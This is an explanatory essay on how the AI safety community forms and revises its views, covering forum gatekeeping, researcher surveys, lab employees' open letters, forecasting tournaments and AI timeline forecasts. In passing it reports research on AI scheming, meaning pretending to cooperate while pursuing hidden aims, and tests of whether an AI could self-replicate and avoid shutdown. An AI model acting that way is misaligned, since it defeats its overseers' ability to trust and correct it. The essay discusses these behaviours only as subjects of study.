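Online forums let researchers publish without company review or slow journals, but they have their own gatekeepers. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members. Applicants can earn that trust by posting plenty of good alignment work on LessWrong, but the moderators say that a job in alignment is not sufficient. People whose opinions already prevail therefore help decide who else can join.

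Readers also vote on posts, so authors can see which ones the community likes. A commenter under Joey's essay imagined a MIRI researcher who posts an original idea and gets a high score, although 80% of the influence other people had on the idea came from MIRI colleagues. The commenter knew little about MIRI and meant it as an example of any isolated organisation. Kokotajlo objected that this would be a filter bubble, not deference, and that people from MIRI deferred less than almost anyone he knew in effective altruism. The distinction matters because asking people to say when they are deferring would not help a researcher who isn't deferring but has heard too few objections from outside the organisation.

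Some researchers see little need for outsiders. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at mainstream machine learning venues. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also cites a paper about research on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. The paper compares this research to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. It notes that a small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming, and warns of groupthink. It takes the risk itself seriously but calls for better evidence.

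The critics acknowledge that the forums have advantages. Transformer praises their detailed, good-faith discussions and quick replies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Slower review by strangers might catch more shared mistakes, but the system a paper describes may be out of date by the time the review is finished.

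### What researchers think their colleagues believe

If these pressures make people hide their doubts, researchers may misjudge what their colleagues think. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, tested this in the spring of 2024. About 125 alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). They first gave their own opinion and later predicted what the alignment community as a whole believed.

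The predictions were wrong on several important questions:

- Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within five years. They predicted that the community did expect it.
- Most rejected the idea that making AI more capable and making it safe are mutually exclusive goals. They predicted that the community would accept it.
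- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work, collaboration and people skills.

Respondents were much better at predicting which research their colleagues found promising than at predicting their colleagues' AGI timelines. They correctly ranked interpretability and tests of AI systems at the top and more theoretical work at the bottom. Perhaps this is because researchers' work shows which research they favor, whereas they can keep their timelines private. People who expect AGI soon may also write about it more, which would make their view look more common than it is. The survey didn't test either explanation.

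AE Studio was looking for something like the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinion. The results look more like pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view that they think most of the others hold. Both can occur at once. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years, and they guess that 80% of the group agrees with them. The other 70 guess that 55% of the group expects it. Each camp gives a higher estimate for its own view than the other camp does, which is a false consensus effect. Yet the average guess is 62.5%, so the group still mistakes a minority view for the majority's. To test for false consensus, AE Studio would have to compare the guesses of people who hold a view with those of people who don't, but the published averages combine the two groups.

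The sample also limits what the survey can show. AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, though their accurate predictions about research suggest that they knew the field fairly well. If researchers who ignored the post expected AGI sooner than the respondents did, the respondents may have been right about the community's timelines but had unusual timelines themselves.

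Because of these mistakes, newcomers who defer to what "the field" thinks may be deferring to an opinion that few people hold. In 2024, respondents attributed shorter timelines to most researchers than they gave as their own view. A newcomer who thinks that colleagues prize intelligence above everything also has more reason to hide their deference.

### Rewards for disagreeing

Disagreement can also raise a researcher's standing. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay suggested that beginners in effective altruism gain status by learning the established views, while people who want to join the leading thinkers have to contribute something original. If so, established researchers have less reason to copy one another, and their opinions may be more independent than those of their followers. The reader thought this made the community healthier than most, but offered it only as an impression.

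The forums also publish criticism of their own leading figures. Ben Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's forecasts appeared on one of them, and the same forum's users gave Joey's complaint about their deference a score of 154. Transformer published its article on the field's insularity even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Such criticism is easy to find, which counts against the idea that social pressure silences everyone. But it doesn't show how many people have kept quiet, because there is no record of those who decided not to post.

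Rewarding people for defying those with more experience can also mislead a community. In a reply to Schubert in June 2022, Joey argued that some of the most valuable projects in effective altruism had gone ahead against the advice of older and more experienced people. One of his two examples was FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It went bankrupt that November, which suggests that the advice against it had some merit.

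Staff at AI companies have also dissented in public. In 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that they urged their leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They were asking their employers to turn down a powerful customer and support a competitor, so they are unlikely to have signed just to please their managers.

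### What signatures show when the boss has signed too

A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The public list had 1,134 signatures when a GitHub user copied it that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The next day, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies.

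| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The 1,134 signatures should not be treated as independent judgements. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also quotes a company statement from OpenAI that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. The request suited the companies' interests too, so employees who signed were not taking a stand against their employers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies' leaders were coming to think that a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down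 alone.

A signature on a letter, like a colleague's endorsement, is weak evidence of agreement if people who disagree would often give it too. Suppose that when a company takes no position on a letter, 30% of the employees who agree with it sign, along with 3% of those who don't. Each signature then multiplies the odds that its signer agrees by ten. If the chief executive signs first, perhaps 40% of those who agree and 10% of those who don't will sign. The list will be longer, but each signature will multiply the odds by only four.

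Even people who signed sincerely may have taken their beliefs from others. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and many of them probably learned the arguments from the same few authors. That could explain why nearly half the names came from Anthropic, but so could pressure to follow its leaders, or organisers having more friends there. The table can't show which explanation is right, or how many people at each company saw the letter and decided not to sign.

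The public list doesn't seem to have set off a large cascade of signatures. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August, and about 86% of those people had already signed when akrolsmir copied the list on the first day. In September Fortune (2026) still reported more than 1,300. But the organisers must have collected many signatures before publication, and employees may have known which of their colleagues and managers had signed.

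The anonymous signatures may be better evidence of what people privately believed, because signing anonymously could not have impressed a manager. On the first day 267 signers, almost a quarter of the total, withheld their names, and many of them worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some may have expected trouble from colleagues or future employers, and others may just have wanted privacy.

Seventy people explained their signatures in public comments, and their reasons differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow it down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. An OpenAI employee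 called his endorsement "conflicted" because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology.

The letter could attract all these people because its demands were so modest. Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed it, though Coxon resigned from Amodei's company in protest about six weeks later. A newcomer would learn more about how dangerous the signatories think AI is from their comments than from the number of signatures.

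Some people signed mainly to let others know they would support a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. A Google engineer similarly argued that companies and countries can coordinate only once each knows that the others also want to slow down. Chief executives' signatures are especially useful for this purpose because chief executives, unlike most of their employees, can commit their companies to a slowdown.

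## What happened when disagreeing experts argued at length

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann published a theorem about disagreement that also assumes common knowledge. It concerns two people with the same prior, meaning that they would have given every possibility the same probability before seeing any evidence. They then see different evidence, and each updates on it correctly. If each knows the other's updated probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

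The two people can reach agreement by telling each other their probabilities, without sharing their evidence. In the earlier game, a marble drawn from the bag matches the main colour 70% of the time. If Anna draws a red marble, she is 70% sure that the bag is mostly red. If Ben draws a blue one, he puts the chance at 30%. Once they announce these figures, each can work out what the other drew, and both move to 50%. With more complicated evidence, they may need to announce revised figures several times before they agree.

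If two people know each other's estimates of AI risk and still disagree, at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed, and probably several have. Researchers don't seem to share a prior, as Larsen's disagreement with the superforecasters over the right base rate suggests. Nobody can update perfectly on years of reading. Trust matters too. Ben can learn from Anna's figure only if he trusts that she looked at her marble properly, and a researcher who attributes a colleague's 20% estimate to groupthink will learn little from it.

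An organised debate can fix some of this by getting people to define catastrophe the same way, learn each other's arguments and see each other's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts useful for policy, has run two such debates about AI risk.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change or threats to humanity in general. Only 32 of the specialists were AI experts.

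FRI couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it mostly rewarded other things. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn money by making arguments that persuaded others, correctly forecasting smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and guessing what other participants would estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed rewarding such guesses on questions that can't be resolved soon enough. Rewarding them gives people a reason to study how their opponents think, but someone who correctly guesses that the experts will answer 3% has shown only that they understand the experts.

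The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. For extinction from any cause, FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

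*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over dozens of questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought many superforecasters seemed to regard recent progress as hype. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery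 how an AI could understand causes. After McCluskey told them about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on this, they began to think the problem might be solvable.

Other participants recalled that the two sides began to debate only after months of work, in written comments, when many people were already tired. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also unusual in that 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the experts' opinions had a common source, the superforecasters were right not to treat each one as independent evidence.

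Most people in both groups expected AI to match humans by 2100, so timing was not their main disagreement. When a later FRI survey asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. They mostly doubted that such an AI would kill everyone.

Karger and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias could be another explanation. Perfect Bayesian reasoners would have moved towards each other, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views might not, especially if a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. The participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how much AI risk other participants would predict. Both findings fit this explanation, but extreme long-range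 forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Anyone who believed that AI would be harmless until it surpassed humans, and lethal soon afterwards, would make the same forecasts.

One reader, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, did lower his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI in response to the tournament, from 33% to 20–25%. He thought the sceptical arguments that McCluskey had reported were poor, but felt he ought to give weight to experts and forecasters with good incentives. His new estimate is what he would get by giving the AI experts' 3% about 27–43% of the weight and his original estimate the rest.

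### Eight weeks with fewer people and one question

FRI's second attempt, in April and May 2023, dealt with most of the complaints about the format. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. All the sceptics had taken part in the tournament, given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

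The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on AI and other material that Open Philanthropy staff suggested. Over the eight weeks, the two groups debated on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

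The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The medians moved slightly closer together. The concerned group's median odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. But the sceptics' average went down while their median went up, so they did not clearly become more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. They might have changed their minds without any debate,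 and the project had no comparison group to test this.

These results suggest that the disagreement wasn't just a misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. They don't show how a typical person would respond to 80 hours of argument. FRI had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through a tournament full of arguments about AI, so people who were easy to persuade were less likely to qualify.

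The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The answers had to be available by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

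A made-up example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a concerned researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that testers find these abilities by 2030. If they do, the researcher will put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and otherwise at 20%, so the current estimate is 25%. A sceptic gives the discovery a 25% chance, and would put the risk at 0.25% after it and at 0.05% without it, which makes 0.1% now. The gap between them is 24.9 points. It will widen to 29.75 if the testers find the abilities and narrow to 19.95 if they don't. An observer who gives the discovery a 37.5% chance, halfway between the two, should expect a gap of:

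0.375 × 29.75 + 0.625 × 19.95 = 23.6 points

The expected gap is about 5% smaller than the current one, which is similar to FRI's result. If the sceptic and the researcher had given the discovery the same probability, the expected gap would not have shrunk at all. Neither can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because that would be a reason to change it now. A question therefore narrows the gap between two people on average only if they predict different answers to it. In the tournament, FRI found that experts and superforecasters often made similar predictions about AI's near future.

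The groups differed much more about the long-run pace of change. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Very bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, a broader category than existential catastrophe. Some sceptics objected to being treated as unconcerned, and one wrote that a 1% risk was high.

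Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to beliefs that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that humans had wiped out many species less intelligent than themselves. These starting points work like different priors, so Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect the disagreement to disappear after eight weeks of discussion.

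Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this was probably because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though social pressure might also play a part. Relying on colleagues in this way is sensible, provided that some of them are examining the evidence for themselves.

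### A medal that few forecasters expected

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI progress at length in late 2021 and had trouble finding something to bet on. They looked for near-term events to which they gave different probabilities, and one they found was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

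Participants in the tournament also forecast whether AI systems would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

A Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

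| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |

Yudkowsky did best, but all four scored far worse than they would have by guessing 50%. That doesn't make any of them a bad forecaster, because an event with a 16% chance still happens about one time in six.

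The medal is weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is the better forecaster, since both expected AI to fail. Yudkowsky gave the medal twice the probability that Christiano did. An observer who trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If AI had failed, the observer would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84. Suppose that Yudkowsky was right and that events like this happen 16% of the time. In bits, where one bit doubles the odds, the average evidence in his favour from each such question would be:

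0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.92) ≈ 0.05

Odds of 20 to 1 take 4.3 bits, so the observer would typically need nearly 90 independent questions of this kind.

Christiano had suggested beforehand that the winner of the bet should gain weight by two to one, but even that may be too much. A commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. His own forecast had been below 4% until he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and doubled it. He also believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a forecast above 16%. If so, Yudkowsky's forecast was close to ordinary opinion among specialists and is little evidence of special insight.

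The superforecasters did worse by a larger margin. Yudkowsky had given the medal seven times the probability they did, and the experts had given it nearly four times. But Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts some months before the tournament, and the forecasts may not all have been about exactly the same event. In comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had mentioned the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. In July 2025, one reader of Christiano's post thought the result was close to a win for Yudkowsky but might not yet meet the strict terms of the bet.

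The medal is mainly evidence about how fast AI is advancing. Christiano had written in advance that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The medal is very weak evidence about whether advanced AI would be lethal, because AI that improves quickly could be safe or dangerous.

### Whether the accurate forecasters were more worried

FRI has since scored many more of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. These included the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Both groups had expected slower progress, but the experts had given the actual results on these four an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters'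 9.7%.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Specialists may expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do, which would have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' less accurate. However, four AI results and two climate results are too few to be sure.

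Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat the formula that extended trends.

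The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants with better short-term accuracy gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose estimates of long-term risk are most credible.

This result should make newcomers wary of claims that the best forecasters are relaxed about AI, or that they are alarmed. It doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-term risk, because scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, which can hide a real correlation. Luck matters even more when many of the questions are about unlikely events that didn't happen. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared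 by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

The experts lead on AI questions, but FRI reported in 2026 that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

### Whether sceptics lack the arguments

Many people who worry about AI suspect that the sceptics have never studied the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this among AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics. Only 9.3%, at most about ten people, were AI safety researchers. Most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

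The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many respondents held some beliefs from each cluster. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

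Respondents also said how well they knew some AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help AIs with very different goals. Only 21% said they knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had only heard of it or had never heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

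The link was stronger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of respondents who knew this term well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The survey can't establish that reading about AI safety makes people more concerned, because concern may also lead people to read about it. Researchers who find the danger plausible have more reason to look up the literature than those who find it silly. The safety researchers make cause and effect even harder to separate, since their job requires them to know the terms and attracts people who are already worried.

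By a rough calculation, those few people could account for part of the gap between respondents who knew scalable oversight well and those who didn't know the term. About 26 respondents knew it well, and about four of them (15%) agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know the term. Suppose that all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and that none of them agreed, which is roughly what their average answer suggests. Then four of the remaining 16 agreed, or 25%, and the gap falls from 26 points to 16. If three more of those 16 had agreed, there would have been no gap.

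Respondents may also have known an argument without knowing its name. Half of them expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them barely knew the term. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. If unfamiliarity with safety research explained scepticism, a sceptic could equally claim that unfamiliarity with machine learning explained concern.

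The survey included an experiment on whether reading about AI risk causes concern. Respondents read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and then rated the same statements again. Any shift towards concern was too small to distinguish from chance. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading can't make anyone familiar with a field.

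FRI's collaboration tested the same idea on far fewer people, who did far more reading. By the end, its 11 sceptics could explain the case for AI risk accurately, but their estimates had hardly changed, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain why they remained sceptical. It may still explain the views of some of Field's respondents, most of whom had never spent 80 hours on the question. To find out, someone could randomly assign machine learning students to either a full course on AI safety or another course, then compare the two groups' views a year later.

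## How far forecasts of AI's arrival have moved

The participants in FRI's debates hardly changed their minds in a few months of argument. Over several years, forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved much further, some by decades. Anyone who defers to another person's AI timeline is therefore relying on a forecast that the person may soon change.

### Who answers the surveys of AI researchers

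The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists earlier surveys with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 researchers in the title responded in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so even the newest figures are almost two years old.

The respondents have published at leading machine learning venues, but few study forecasting or AI safety. For the latest survey, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers think the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those staff see the newest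 systems first, but they also have the strongest financial interest in rapid progress, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would improve the forecast.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when this will be feasible, which could be long before businesses adopt the machines. They must assume that science continues without major disruption, so a war that halted chip production would not count against their forecasts.

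The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the time remaining had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

The date then jumped to 2047 in 2023 and moved to 2042 in December 2024. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, which may explain much of the jump. The organisers also went from two venues to six, so some of the jump could reflect a change in who was asked. The last two surveys both used six venues, so the five-year change between them is easier to attribute to a change of opinion.

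Some critics suspect that experts always predict advanced AI is about the same distance away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an older finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to put it 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The AI Impacts series doesn't follow that pattern, since the predicted time remaining fell by 27 years over about eight years. However, it now stands at 18 years, which is within that range. The critics will have a better case if the next few surveys also put advanced AI about 18 years away.

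### How much depends on the wording

The 2023 survey's forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is calculated from all the responses, and no respondent need have named that year. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the probabilities for each year, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

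In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers and found that these two ways of asking give different results, although they ought to give similar ones. When asked for a year, the median respondent to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. When asked for a probability, the median respondent gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The wording alone therefore shifted the date for a 50% chance by 20 years, slightly more than the combined forecast moved between 2016 and 2024.

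The surveys also ask about full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put this much later than the date when machines can do every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 survey, gives 2116 for all occupations, 69 years after its date for all tasks. In December 2024 the gap was still 56 years, and Portfolio reports that the authors don't know why it is so large.

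Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and got a date of 2073. He was very unsure about taking the median of people's probabilities where earlier analysts had taken the average. He was more confident that summaries should show how widely the respondents disagree. For automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. He also found that reports quote the date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations, so a newcomer who has heard that "experts say 2047" probably hasn't heard the later date.

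Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, if the wording stays the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 100 years. In 2023, the median answer to the same form of the question was 70 years. That moves the date from 2116 to 2093, and the comparison requires no curve-fitting or averaging. AI researchers seem to expect automation sooner than they used to, though their answers leave it unclear when they expect it.

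Forecast dates are not directly comparable when surveys define AI's arrival differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050, almost the same as the latest AI Impacts result. The earlier poll defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than outperforming everyone at everything, as the AI Impacts definition requires.

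### Forecasts from AI safety researchers

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. A transformative AI is one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. Part of the change came from a lower bar, because she was now thinking more specifically of an AI that could automate research and development, which she thought might be easier to achieve than what she had pictured before. The ten-year shift therefore overstates how much her opinion of AI progress had changed.

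In a published discussion in November 2023, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Epoch researcher Ege Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. By 2025 Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated around 2045, 18 years earlier than his previous answer to nearly the same question.

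Kokotajlo initially moved his own dates later. His group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and lengthened its timelines that December. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that he now expected its main developments around 2030. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

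By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were moving their forecasts earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In about three months, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

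Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he reduced the horizon that an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the date is to these two numbers. Suppose the horizon is now one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three working years takes log₂(6,000), or about 12.5, doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes about 11 doublings, which is 44 months at 4 months each. Together, the two changes bring the automated coder forward by just over two years.

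Their real model gives earlier dates because it allows the doublings to speed up. Measurements, including METR's results for new models, supported the first change. The second was a judgement, which Kokotajlo explained by citing how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. The group later acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore adds methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers. The group's timelines became only slightly shorter, and they said they were somewhat more confident.

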